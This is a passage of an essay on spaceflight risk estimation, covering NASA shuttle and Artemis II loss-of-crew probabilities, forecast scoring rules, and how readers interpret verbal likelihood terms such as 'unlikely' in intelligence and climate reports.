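Feynman's *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle* gives a looser version, in which an unbroken run of successful flights shows that the risk per flight is probably below one in the number flown. But at a risk of 1 in 24, all of 24 flights would succeed 36 percent of the time, so "probably" is weak here. Both versions also assume that the next flight will be like the earlier ones, and Challenger's last launch was colder than any before it.

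### What damaged seals could add

Under the rule of three, a flight that lands with a half-burnt seal counts as a success. An analyst who treats such damage as a precursor to failure can learn more from the same flights by estimating separately how often the damage occurs and how often it would destroy the vehicle. Suppose hot gas eroded a booster seal on one flight in four. The risk from eroded seals could then be as low as 1 in 100,000 only if no more than 1 eroded seal in 25,000 burned all the way through. Engineers can debate the 1-in-25,000 figure before a fatal accident, and it would have been hard to defend when measured erosion was up to twice what NASA's own model predicted.

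Warning signs still need to be interpreted, and NASA officials had taken the O-ring erosion as a sign of safety. Feynman compared their reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette, because the damage varied between flights and between joints for reasons nobody understood.

Kaplan later used Bayesian analysis, a method of revising an estimate as evidence comes in, and found that the near misses before Challenger could have indicated a much higher failure probability than NASA's (cited in Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001, *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*). The early official studies could not reach that result because NASA had required their analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data, including an estimate of 1 in 100,000 for a booster failure.

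### Scoring the two estimates

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast based on the stated probability and the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability of loss and the outcome, where a loss counts as 1 and a safe flight as 0. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better under both rules, and forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe.

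| Penalty | Forecast of 1 in 100 | Forecast of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, one safe flight | 0.0001 | 0.0000000001 |
| Brier, one loss | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Brier, total for 135 flights | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| Logarithmic, one safe flight | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Logarithmic, one loss | 4.6 | 11.5 |
| Logarithmic, total for 135 flights | 10.5 | 23.0 |

The forecast of 1 in 100 scores better than the forecast of 1 in 100,000 on both totals, but their Brier totals are nearly the same. The Brier score depends on the difference between the probabilities, and 0.01 and 0.00001 are less than 0.01 apart. The logarithmic score depends on their ratio, so a forecaster who calls something almost impossible gets a much worse score if it happens. This makes the logarithmic score the better choice for rare disasters.

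Under either rule, the score from one flight is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Management's figure would have scored better on 133 of the 135 flights, each time by a tiny amount. On the two losses, a forecast of a 50 percent chance of disaster would have beaten everyone's, with a logarithmic penalty of 0.7. On any single flight, the best score goes to whoever gave the highest probability to what happened, whether or not they had good reason to. Calibration can be measured only over many forecasts. An organisation that wants to test its forecasters sooner can ask them about more common events, such as whether a seal will erode on the next flight.

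### The assessments after Challenger

NASA's first major estimate after the accident was again prompted by nuclear safety rules, because Galileo still needed permission to fly. A contractor completed the study in December 1988 and put the chance of losing a shuttle between launch and the release of its payload at 1 in 78, with an uncertainty of a factor of 2, or a range from about 1 in 39 to 1 in 156. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, the analysts concentrated on accidents that could threaten the plutonium. They carried the uncertainty about each component's failure rate through to the total, and 1 in 78 was the median of the resulting distribution.

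In 1995, NASA paid for the first probabilistic risk assessment meant to cover every phase of a mission. Its analysts used fault trees, which trace a failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and event trees, which follow a fault forward to its possible outcomes. They ran short of resources, so they assumed some components added negligible risk and left them out. They also omitted some outside causes, such as tiny meteoroids striking parts other than the heat-shield tiles. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report the result as between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230.

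NASA's risk estimates fell as safe flights accumulated. The New York Times (2005) reported that NASA officials put the risk at 1 in 50 when flights resumed in 1988, then at 1 in 145, 1 in 161 and, in 1998, 1 in 254. More realistic studies in the early 2000s brought the figure back to 1 in 123. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett give the 1998 figure as 1 in 234 in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, citing an unpublished analysis that did not integrate the parts of the vehicle. They list 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 for the full probabilistic risk assessments that NASA made after Columbia.

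The flight record can't show which of these estimates was best. NASA flew 110 missions after Challenger and lost one. That outcome is only about 1.2 times as likely if the risk per mission was 1 in 78 as it is if the risk was 1 in 234, so a reader choosing between the two estimates has to examine what each study included.

Accounts of the official estimate before Challenger differ. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's director of shuttle operations, later gave it as 1 in 10,000 in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, ten times the risk that Silveira and Lovingood had stated in 1986.

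### The retrospective study

In 2011, NASA analysts used three decades of experience to estimate how dangerous the early shuttle flights had been. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the then-current shuttle PRA to recalculate the risk at milestone flights, starting with the first and allowing for major redesigns and other historical events. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relayed Florida Today's report that the estimated risk was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 at the end of the programme. Benjamin and colleagues give Hamlin's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12.

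By this reckoning, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was also about ten times too low for the early flights, partly because several of them had estimated only the boosters or the engines. The closest early estimate for the whole vehicle, about 1 in 35, was still about three times too low. Benjamin and colleagues attribute it to Weatherwax's 1983 work on launch data.

The retrospective figures fit the record only if NASA was lucky at first. If the risk of loss was 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 8 percent, and 25 flights would bring two or three losses on average. NASA had one. But the chance of one loss or none was 27 percent, so the record does not refute the study. Hindsight may also have raised the estimates, because analysts who know which parts failed may overestimate how likely those failures were.

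Hamlin found that the risk fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents, and hardly at all over the first 25 flights. NASA had kept flying without fixing the main sources of danger, so more successful flights did not mean a safer vehicle. The risk also rose at times. In the late 1990s, a change in how NASA applied foam insulation to the fuel tank increased debris strikes and raised the total risk by about 80 percent, according to Benjamin and colleagues. NASA's published risk estimate was at or near its lowest at the time.

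John Shannon, the shuttle programme manager, told Florida Today that there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. NASA could not have known the exact number, but Weatherwax's estimate and the damaged seals had already given it reason to think the risk was far above 1 in 100,000.

### Failures that the totals leave out

A PRA made before Challenger would have helped, but its estimate of the risk would have been too low. Benjamin and colleagues tested this by removing from the retrospective model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They concluded that the actual risk just before the 25th flight was about five times what a detailed PRA would have predicted at the time. The actual risk was about 1 in 10, so the PRA would have given roughly 1 in 50. The factor of five is approximate because it depends on one author's judgment of which probabilities to change.

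Probabilistic risk assessment works well for failures that spread between components through connections the engineers designed, but much less well for interactions nobody intended. In the Challenger accident, hot gas escaping from a booster joint struck the fuel tank beside it. In the Columbia accident, foam from the tank punctured the edge of the wing. Tests of a booster, tank or wing on its own would probably not have revealed either sequence, and NASA could not afford enough tests of the whole vehicle under flight conditions to do so.

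Engineers knew before the Challenger accident that cold could make the seals fail, and before the Columbia accident that foam could damage the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that carried the crew. They listed both hazards but gave them too little weight. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this largely to overconfidence after earlier successes and to poorly validated models.

A risk analysis from the early 1990s, about a decade before Columbia was lost, also came close to predicting the failure. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, it found that the black tiles under the orbiter contributed about 10 percent of the shuttle's total risk. Two tiles had failed in flight by then, one of them after a hit by debris that probably came from the tank's insulation. The analysis identified the interaction between the tank and the heat shield, which different NASA centres managed separately, but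 it did not predict the accident exactly, because the foam that destroyed Columbia broke a wing-edge panel rather than a tile.

Nuclear power's accident record allows a similar check. The Reactor Safety Study, an early American PRA from 1975, put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2012, three such accidents had occurred worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000. The study had not allowed for the poor control-room instruments that contributed to the Three Mile Island accident, and risk analyses at the time left out the kind of errors operators made at Chernobyl. The comparison is rough because the study covered American reactors and Chernobyl was a Soviet one.

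Some engineers therefore want a margin between the calculated risk and the limit. NASA requires reserves for cost, schedule and mass, but its safety policies had not required them for risk estimates. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts, objected in its 2014 annual report. It warned that the actual risk of flying NASA's new Space Launch System rocket and Orion capsule could be significantly higher than calculated, especially on early flights, and called for "a healthy margin" between the calculated risk and the acceptable limit.

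Benjamin and colleagues suggest a margin of about four times the known risk for a complex new system, because they found that unrecognised and underrated risks typically add that much. If NASA will tolerate a loss-of-crew probability of 1 in 100, the PRA total should be no higher than 1 in 500, which leaves 4 in 500 for everything the analysts missed or underrated. The proposed ratio is about one for a cautious design based on proven technology, and as much as nine for a rushed programme with new technology and rigid management. These ratios rest on a handful of programmes, mostly in spaceflight, and the choice of ratio is a judgment. But the margin appears as a separate number, so a reader who thinks it too small can change it.

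### How NASA classified Columbia's foam

By the time of Columbia's last flight, NASA had been making probabilistic risk assessments of the shuttle for years, but managers still used risk categories expressed in words to decide whether a particular problem should stop a launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how they classified the loss of foam from the fuel tank. The original design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the vehicle. But foam came off on most flights, and engineers and managers increasingly treated it as a maintenance problem.

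The shuttle programme used two labels for hazards that did not have to stop a flight. An "accepted risk" was a threat that NASA knew about and understood, could not completely eliminate, and considered unlikely to recur. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that the threat was understood and posed no danger to the crew or vehicle.

NASA offices used both labels for the same event in 1992, after a piece of foam about 26 inches long broke off the left bipod ramp, a foam wedge where the tank joined the orbiter. The office responsible for integrating the vehicle recorded the damage as an accepted risk in Integration Hazard Report 37. The project office for the tank wrote that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". The offices disagreed, but the shuttle could fly under either label, so nobody had to resolve the disagreement.

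In October 2002, Atlantis lost a large piece of the same ramp. A working group recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which NASA would have had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. Managers instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause, and the deadline slipped past Columbia's flight. At the readiness review for the next mission, on 31 October, the tank project's manager presented slides stating that foam loss had never been a safety-of-flight issue. After discussion, the participants agreed to call the foam loss an "accepted risk", and officials signed the flight certificate.

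One slide described the probability of losing ramp foam as "no higher/no lower than previous flights" but gave no figure for those flights. NASA's headquarters safety office gave a 99 percent probability that foam would not come off the same area. It based this on 61 flights, which left out three earlier losses. It also treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although NASA had never seen the right one do so. The office probably reached its figure by counting one loss among the 122 ramps on those flights, which is 0.8 percent. The Board counted seven losses from the left ramp in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 percent.

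The Board could correct the 99 percent estimate because the office had stated its method. But the figure covered only the chance that foam would come off, and the decision also depended on the chance that loose foam would destroy the orbiter. At the time, managers knew of four flights on which the ramp had shed foam, and all four had landed safely. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, four harmless cases are too few to rule out even a 50 percent chance that the next one would end in disaster.

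The records show who accepted the risk from foam, when, and on what argument. They also show that "accepted risk" was wrong by NASA's own definition, since the foam kept coming off and nobody fully understood why. Neither the label nor the slides gave a probability of losing the orbiter, so a reader can't tell what probability managers thought they were accepting. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff frequently accepted critical risks "without qualitative or quantitative support", even when they had tools for a fuller assessment.

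The readiness review documents for Columbia's January 2003 flight do not discuss the October foam loss. Programme rules did not require them to, because managers had recorded the loss as an action rather than an anomaly.

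## Why NASA gave no number for Artemis II

After the shuttle stopped flying in 2011, NASA continued to estimate how likely new spacecraft were to kill their crews, and it published several of the results. It also made a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts around the moon on the first crewed lunar flight since 1972. In March 2026, however, NASA officials declined to give the PRA's overall estimate of the risk to the crew. Their reasons deserve attention because they knew the history of the shuttle estimates and had their own model to criticise.

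### The March review

The flight readiness review lasted through 11 March and most of 12 March. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026) reports a "go" poll for a launch attempt on 1 April, with some work still to finish, and gives no estimate of the risk. Wattles reports in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* that John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said participants had some quiet time to raise dissenting concerns and nobody did.

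A unanimous "go" can cover widely different estimates of the risk, just as a shared rating of "low" can. Estimates were most likely to differ on the heat shield. Orion, the crew capsule, had come back from its uncrewed flight around the moon in 2022, Artemis I, with divots and cracks in the shield. NASA's engineers concluded that the material was not porous enough, so gas built up inside it until it cracked. They proposed to fly Artemis II with a similar shield on a steeper path through the atmosphere, to avoid the kind of heating that had caused the damage. Hill, who led an independent review of this plan, told The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* that he had expected to reject it but was persuaded. Some critics outside NASA thought the plan was not enough. Lori Glaze, the acting head of NASA's exploration programmes, said everyone at the review agreed that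 the shield was good, but a later reader can't learn from that how likely anyone thought it was to fail.

At the press conference after the review, reporters asked several times for a figure. "I wouldn't actually put a number on it," Glaze said. Honeycutt did mention some numbers, according to Wall's *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (2026). He said that new rockets have succeeded on about half of their first flights, and that a crewed programme that launches regularly could expect to fail about 1 time in 50 on its second or third flight. But the Space Launch System (SLS), the Artemis rocket, had flown only once, about three and a half years earlier. He concluded that the risk of failure for Artemis II was probably between 1 in 50 and 1 in 2.

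These limits are 25 times apart. Honeycutt was talking about the chance of the mission failing to go "exactly like we want to", not the chance of the crew dying. Such a failure could include an engine problem that sends the crew home early, or a rocket failure that they escape. The loss-of-crew probability should therefore be lower than whatever figure he had in mind, but we can't tell from his remarks how much lower.

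SpaceQ (2026) misreported one of Honeycutt's numbers when it wrote that a mature programme would have "a 1 in 50 chance of a fully successful mission". This wording turns a 2 percent chance of failure into a 98 percent one. A reader of Zimmerman's *A day-by-day description of the entire Artemis-2 manned mission* posted a rough transcript of the exchange, in which Honeycutt asked the reporters not to leave saying that the odds were 1 in 2.

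### The inspector general's 1 in 30

Two days before the review ended, NASA's inspector general published an audit of the moon landers, *NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts*. The audit gave a loss-of-crew threshold of 1 in 30 for an Artemis mission. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*, that threshold covers the first two landing missions from launch to splashdown, and the threshold for operations at the moon is 1 in 40.

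Artemis II had no lander, so the threshold does not apply to it directly. If the 1 in 40 is part of the 1 in 30, that leaves a risk of about 1 in 120 for the rest of the mission. Artemis II flew roughly that part of the mission, in a capsule whose life-support system had never supported a crew in space. The calculation is only a rough guide to the risk NASA would accept.

Wall described the 1 in 30 as the auditors' estimate of the risk, although it is a limit, and said that Honeycutt's range was consistent with it. Outsiders disagreed about whether Artemis II had a limit of its own. The investors' blog 1517 said Artemis had no formal limit, while a commenter on Zimmerman's site cited a 2014 requirement of 1 in 75 for crewed flights of SLS and Orion. NASA could have cleared this up without giving its estimate, by naming the limit and saying whether the estimate met it.

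### The numbers NASA had published before

NASA had been more open about its other new spacecraft, Dragon and Starliner, which SpaceX and Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station.

| Mission | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| First crewed Dragon flight, 2020 | 1 in 276 | Loss of crew |
| Artemis I, 2022, no crew | 1 in 125 | Loss of the Orion capsule |
| First crewed Starliner flight, 2024 | 1 in 295 | Loss of crew |
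| Artemis II, 2026 | None published | |

The Artemis I figure is hard to reconcile with what Honeycutt said later. If a new rocket fails half the time, a 1 in 125 chance of losing the capsule requires the capsule to survive more than 98 percent of those failures. Either the first flight of SLS was much safer than the average first flight, or NASA's 1 in 125 was far too low. The first explanation is plausible because SLS uses engines and boosters derived from the shuttle's, and the historical average includes rockets from less experienced builders. The same argument had arisen over the shuttle's boosters. NASA could have had it in public this time because it had published the 1 in 125.

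The figures for the two station capsules seem much more exact than they can be. Distinguishing a risk of 1 in 276 from one of 1 in 295 by counting accidents would take hundreds of thousands of flights. Both risks are also just below 1 in 270, which TIME reported in 2024 as NASA's limit for a 210-day stay on the station. (Wall, citing the inspector general, gives 1 in 200 for a stay of that length.) A small change in one assumption could have put either capsule above 1 in 270, so a reader needs to know the assumptions more than the third digit.

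### Starliner after its thrusters failed

Starliner took off on 5 June 2024 with the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, who expected to be away for about eight days. NASA already knew of one weakness in the propulsion system that could stop the capsule from making its deorbit burn, the engine firing that brings it home. FLYING put the chance of this at 0.77 percent, or 1 in 130. Engineers had prepared a backup plan. The overall figure of 1 in 295 is consistent with the 1 in 130 only if the backup would save the crew more than half the time, so an outsider with both numbers could see how much NASA was relying on it.

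Five thrusters then failed as Starliner approached the station, and helium leaked from the system that feeds them. The estimate of 1 in 295 was for a capsule whose thrusters worked as the analysts expected, so it no longer applied. NASA could not update the figure because its engineers did not understand the fault well enough to predict how the thrusters would behave on the way down.

Managers argued through the summer about whether to bring the crew home in Starliner. In mid-August the NASA official Ken Bowersox said there was still no consensus on whether the risk was acceptable, SpaceNews reported. Later that month the agency decided unanimously to send Starliner back empty and bring the astronauts home in a Dragon. "It was just too much risk to the crew," said Steve Stich, the programme manager, in Payload's *NASA Finally Chooses Dragon for Starliner Crew Return*. He attributed the decision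 to the engineers' lack of confidence in the thrusters, and the prelaunch figure had no apparent role in it.

The empty capsule landed safely on 7 September, and the thrusters on its service module stayed healthy, according to NASA (2024). The Space Review reported that Stich said afterwards that leaving the astronauts behind had still been right, because nobody had been sure how the thrusters would perform. The safe landing didn't prove the decision wrong. Even with a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, far too high for a crew with another way home, the capsule would have landed safely 95 percent of the time.

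In 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, called Starliner "less reliable for crew survival than other crewed vehicles", according to The Space Review. The earlier published figures came from different years and different stages of each programme, but anyone who used them to choose the safer capsule would have picked Starliner, because they put it slightly ahead of Dragon.

### The case against publishing

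Honeycutt's main reason was the shortage of data, since SLS and Orion had flown together only once, without a crew. A PRA uses tests and records of valves, engines and computers as well as whole flights, but someone still has to judge how the parts behave together in a vehicle that has hardly flown. NASA later estimated that the risk of the early shuttle flights was far higher than its managers had believed, which supports his reasoning.

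Scarce data is a good reason to give a wide range. The 1988 shuttle study gave one, and an Artemis II estimate could have run from, say, 1 in 20 to 1 in 200. Critics could then have argued about the top of the range. A range can also mislead if it is too narrow or if readers remember only the middle. But the managers had to use the same scarce data to decide whether to launch, and a wide range shows how limited the data is better than a "go" does.

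Honeycutt's deeper objection was to the models themselves. He said NASA had pursued loss-of-mission and loss-of-crew numbers, "but I'm not sure we understand what they mean". The agency's modelling, he said, ranks tiny meteoroids and orbital debris as the biggest single risk in human spaceflight, but the last two disasters began during the climb to orbit. He thought a model that put debris first might be misleading its users.

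The example is weaker than it sounds. No shuttle crew died from a debris strike in orbit in 135 flights, but by the rule of three that record is compatible with a debris risk as high as 1 in 45 per flight, so debris could be the largest hazard without having killed anyone yet. Unlike the shuttle, Orion also has a rocket that can pull the capsule away from a failing launcher, so the ascent should account for a smaller share of its risk. However, earlier risk models for the shuttle left out the interactions that destroyed Challenger and Columbia, and debris may come first in NASA's model partly because analysts can calculate its risk more easily than the risk of a failure nobody has thought of.

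Nobody could have this argument from the total alone, because a figure of 1 in 100 looks the same whether debris, the heat shield or the engines contribute most of the risk. Honeycutt could challenge the model because he had seen its ranking of risks, and publishing that ranking would have let outsiders do the same. Within a single model, the ranking may also be more reliable than the total, since an error that inflates every risk equally doesn't change their order. Such an error can still distort comparisons between vehicles, as the case of Starliner and Dragon showed.

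The assumptions matter just as much, and the most important one for Artemis II was probably about the heat shield. NASA could have given one estimate of the risk if the steeper path prevented the cracking and another if it did not. Someone who thought the engineers had explained the damage would have looked at the first, and a critic at the second. Engineers at the review must have discussed the question in much more detail, but the public record of the poll doesn't include their answer.

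In the rough transcript on Zimmerman's site, Honeycutt also argued that NASA understood the risks of the individual components and was assessing the overall risk qualitatively, and that working through problems in detail left a team better off than relying on probabilities. Zimmerman agreed and called such predictions a waste of time. They have a point about priorities, since finding a blocked helium seal, as the Artemis team did that winter, makes a rocket safer in a way that writing down 1 in 75 does not. But an estimate helps managers decide which problem to fix first and whether the remaining danger is worth accepting, and it gives people outside the team something to question.

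Publishing a number also carries political risk. Jones argues in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA ended risk analysis during Apollo to avoid public concern, and a published number can still alarm the public. TIME introduced the station limit by telling readers they would never board a plane with a 1 in 270 chance of not getting home. Honeycutt predicted, to laughter, that his remarks would make "some good reading". Such publicity gives managers a reason to want a smaller figure next time.

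Categories can come under the same pressure. NASA's most serious mishap class, Type A, includes any event that causes at least $2 million of damage or an unexpected loss of controlled flight. Isaacman said that the 2024 Starliner flight clearly qualified and that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the decision not to classify it as Type A, according to *'We almost did have a really terrible day.'* NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* found that NASA took 21 months to apply the label. The inspector general attributed the delay to ambiguities in NASA's reporting rules.

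NASA withheld the number for Artemis II, but numbers still reached the news because Honeycutt improvised some when questioned and journalists took 1 in 30 from an audit of a different kind of mission. A prepared statement could have defined the event, given a range for its probability and listed the main contributors to the risk. It would still have produced some frightening headlines, and officials who expect that may reasonably prefer to say nothing. As a result, later readers can find out who voted to fly and when, but not how dangerous the voters thought the flight was.

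### What the safe return adds

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026, and its crew returned safely. Their return is only weak evidence about which end of Honeycutt's range was closer to the truth. If success means a safe return, it was 50 percent likely at a risk of 1 in 2 and 98 percent likely at a risk of 1 in 50. Someone who thought the two risks equally plausible before launch should afterwards be about 66 percent confident in the lower one. Even 66 percent is too high, because Honeycutt was describing missions that go exactly to plan, and a crew can return safely from many that don't.

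The estimates that people would most like to compare are closer together, so the flight's safe return does little to show which is right. The chance of a safe return was 96.7 percent if the risk was 1 in 30 and 99.2 percent if it was 1 in 125. After two successes in two flights, the upper limit on the rocket's chance of failure, at 95 percent confidence, is still 78 percent. The state of the returned heat shield is better evidence, because the engineers had predicted that the steeper path would prevent the damage seen in 2022, and an inspection can show whether they were right.

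## What readers take "unlikely" and "low" to mean

A risk rating of "unlikely" or "low" conveys an estimate only if readers give the word a meaning similar to the writer's. The 1985 Johnson study included a table that defined "remote" as 1 in 100,000, but many risk documents leave readers to guess. American intelligence analysts have argued about this problem since the 1950s, because officials act on their descriptions of how likely a war or a coup is. Psychologists have since tested how people read such words, and their results help show how much a rating in a launch file or a system card can convey.

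### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". About twenty specialists had worked on the draft of the estimate, and the Board of National Estimates, which produced such papers, had agreed to the wording.

A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

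Some members who approved the sentence therefore thought an attack improbable, while others thought it four times as likely to happen as not. They hadn't noticed that they disagreed, though no one had concealed an opinion. Kent wrote that the board members' failure to communicate with one another shook him more than the misunderstanding at the State Department. This was the 29th estimate in the series, and he wondered how many of the earlier agreements had been real. Kent discovered the differences by questioning the members, much as Feynman did with a written poll at Marshall 35 years later, but Kent asked only after the estimate had gone to its readers.

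### Kent's table and the "poets"

Kent and another board member, the lawyer Max Foster, first tried to fix the meanings of 11 phrases by attaching odds to each. They soon gave this up because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. They tried again, starting with the odds instead of the phrases, and settled on five levels.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
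|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93 percent | 6 points |
| Probable | 75 percent | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50 percent | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30 percent | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7 percent | 5 points |

Kent also reserved the word "possible" for important events to which nobody could assign odds. He didn't want writers to strengthen or weaken it with phrases like "serious possibility" or "barely possible." Readers who saw "possible" on its own would then know that the analysts had no estimate, and could plan for the event anyway.

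Kent's opponents were colleagues he disapprovingly called "poets". One of them accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision". The poets liked expressions such as "may well", which suggest odds without stating any. When Kent called this fudging, they invited him to write something that fudged nothing. They also argued that many readers were poets too, and would miss the exact meaning however carefully a writer chose the word. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it.

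Other colleagues ignored the table or laughed at it. After Foster left, Kent dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary and tried to persuade people one at a time. He could not have enforced a vocabulary, because no drafter would tell the head of the CIA that a phrase he had just written in was not allowed. Other specialists also had their own definitions. Photo interpreters used "possible" for what Kent would have called "probable".

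### The scale in Directive 203

The Defense Intelligence Agency went further than Kent in January 1976, when it began printing percentages in two of its main product lines as an experiment, according to the CIA. The present rules grew out of the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, in which analysts used unexplained statements of confidence and turned out to be badly wrong. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate and the September 11 attacks led to a 2004 law requiring reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty, and then to a 2007 directive.

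The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the American intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), the version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 signed in January 2015, requires analysts to express likelihood in one of two sets of terms and includes a scale that pairs words with numbers.

| First set | Second set | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5 percent |
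| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20 percent |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45 percent |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55 percent |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80 percent |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95 percent |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99 percent |

Analysts must also keep likelihood separate from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence. They may not put both in one sentence, so "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks the rule. They should also tell customers about significant differences between agencies, and express judgments clearly enough for someone to assess their accuracy later. Under these rules, members who put the odds at 20 percent could not honestly have agreed to the same word in the Yugoslavia estimate as members who put them at 80 percent.

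The scale suits questions about coups and elections better than questions about launches. A 1 in 100 chance of losing a shuttle is at the very bottom of the scale, and both 1 in 200 and 1 in 100,000 fall below it. Readers who move between the two fields could also misread "remote", because in Directive 203 it means a chance at least 1,000 times as high as it did in the Johnson study.

Some practitioners dislike the scale for other reasons. A contributor to The Cipher Brief called it "restrictive and cumbersome", partly because analysts do some of their best work in quick emails and phone calls. The writer had sat through debates over whether an event was likely or very likely when "likely" would have been enough for the customer. In the same passage, the writer defined "quite unlikely" as "less than 30 percent", which matches none of the directive's bands.

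### Experiments with readers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a similar scale. "Unlikely" means a chance below 33 percent, "very unlikely" below 10 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the scale. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60 percent of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on a panel report and, for each one, estimated the probability its authors meant and the lowest and highest plausible values.

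The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the panel's table of definitions. The other two groups saw a range of numbers beside each term, either the panel's full range or a narrower part of it.

| Term | Panel's meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
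| Very likely | Above 90 percent | 86 percent | 90 percent |
| Likely | Above 66 percent | 67 percent | 70 percent |
| Unlikely | Below 33 percent | 33 percent | 24 percent |
| Very unlikely | Below 10 percent | 33 percent | 17 percent |

The errors were worst at the low end, which matters most for rare disasters. Without numbers, the median reading of "very unlikely" was more than three times the panel's upper limit for that term, and the same as the median reading of "unlikely". Even with the range printed beside "very unlikely", the median reading was 17 percent, which is above the range. Awkward wording may explain part of this, because the researchers had rewritten some of the panel's statements to get enough negative terms. One rewritten statement said it was very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent. But the researchers found no systematic difference between sentences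 that used the same term, including a straightforward one about ocean circulation.

A larger study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), found the same pattern in almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, readers took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readings closer to the intended ones and made them more alike across languages. Budescu also tried moving the boundaries to match ordinary usage. With boundaries derived from American answers, about 40 percent of Australian and British readings agreed with the scale, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's own boundaries.

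Wintle, Fraser and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Directive 203 (*Verbal probabilities*, 2019). They showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight statements from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They scored each answer by its overlap with the official band. If a reader gives 1–15 percent for "very unlikely", which is officially 5–20 percent, the two ranges share 10 points and together span 19, so the overlap is 53 percent.

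The average overlap was 32 percent when readers saw only the words, and 66 percent when the statement gave the range in brackets. A link to the full table raised it only to 39 percent, and a box that appeared when readers pointed at the word raised it to 40 percent. Fewer than half of the readers given the link clicked on it. Many readers are therefore likely to miss the definition of "low" if a release document leaves it to a separate policy.

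People who work with the same terms may agree more on what they mean. In a survey table from the CIA, both analysts and policy officials most often put "unlikely" at 20 percent, and about four-fifths of each group agreed with that figure within the survey's margin. They differed on "highly likely", which analysts most often put at 90 percent and officials at 80. Engineers who have used a rating scale together for years may also understand each other well, but outsiders and later readers have not had that practice.

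Readers make larger errors with medical terms. The review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pooled studies in which people put numbers on such terms, and found that on average they took "rare" to mean a 10 percent risk. A reader who took the Johnson study's "remote" to mean the same would overestimate the hazard by a factor of 10,000.

The choice of word can also affect what readers think of the experts. The climate panel recommends describing low-probability events with negative terms such as "unlikely" rather than positive ones such as "a small probability". Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) argue against this practice in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. The news report *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025) describes their surveys of more than 4,000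 UK residents, who took some of the panel's words to mean that scientists were "divided" or their predictions implausible. A risk assessor who writes "unlikely" could therefore suggest that experts disagree when they don't, whereas in 1951 the wording hid a real disagreement.

These experiments tested words for likelihood in sentences that named an event. A rating of "low" from an AI developer often gives readers less information. People probably don't agree more closely about "low" than about "unlikely", but we can't tell from the climate and intelligence results how much they disagree about "low".

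### What forecasters lose by rounding

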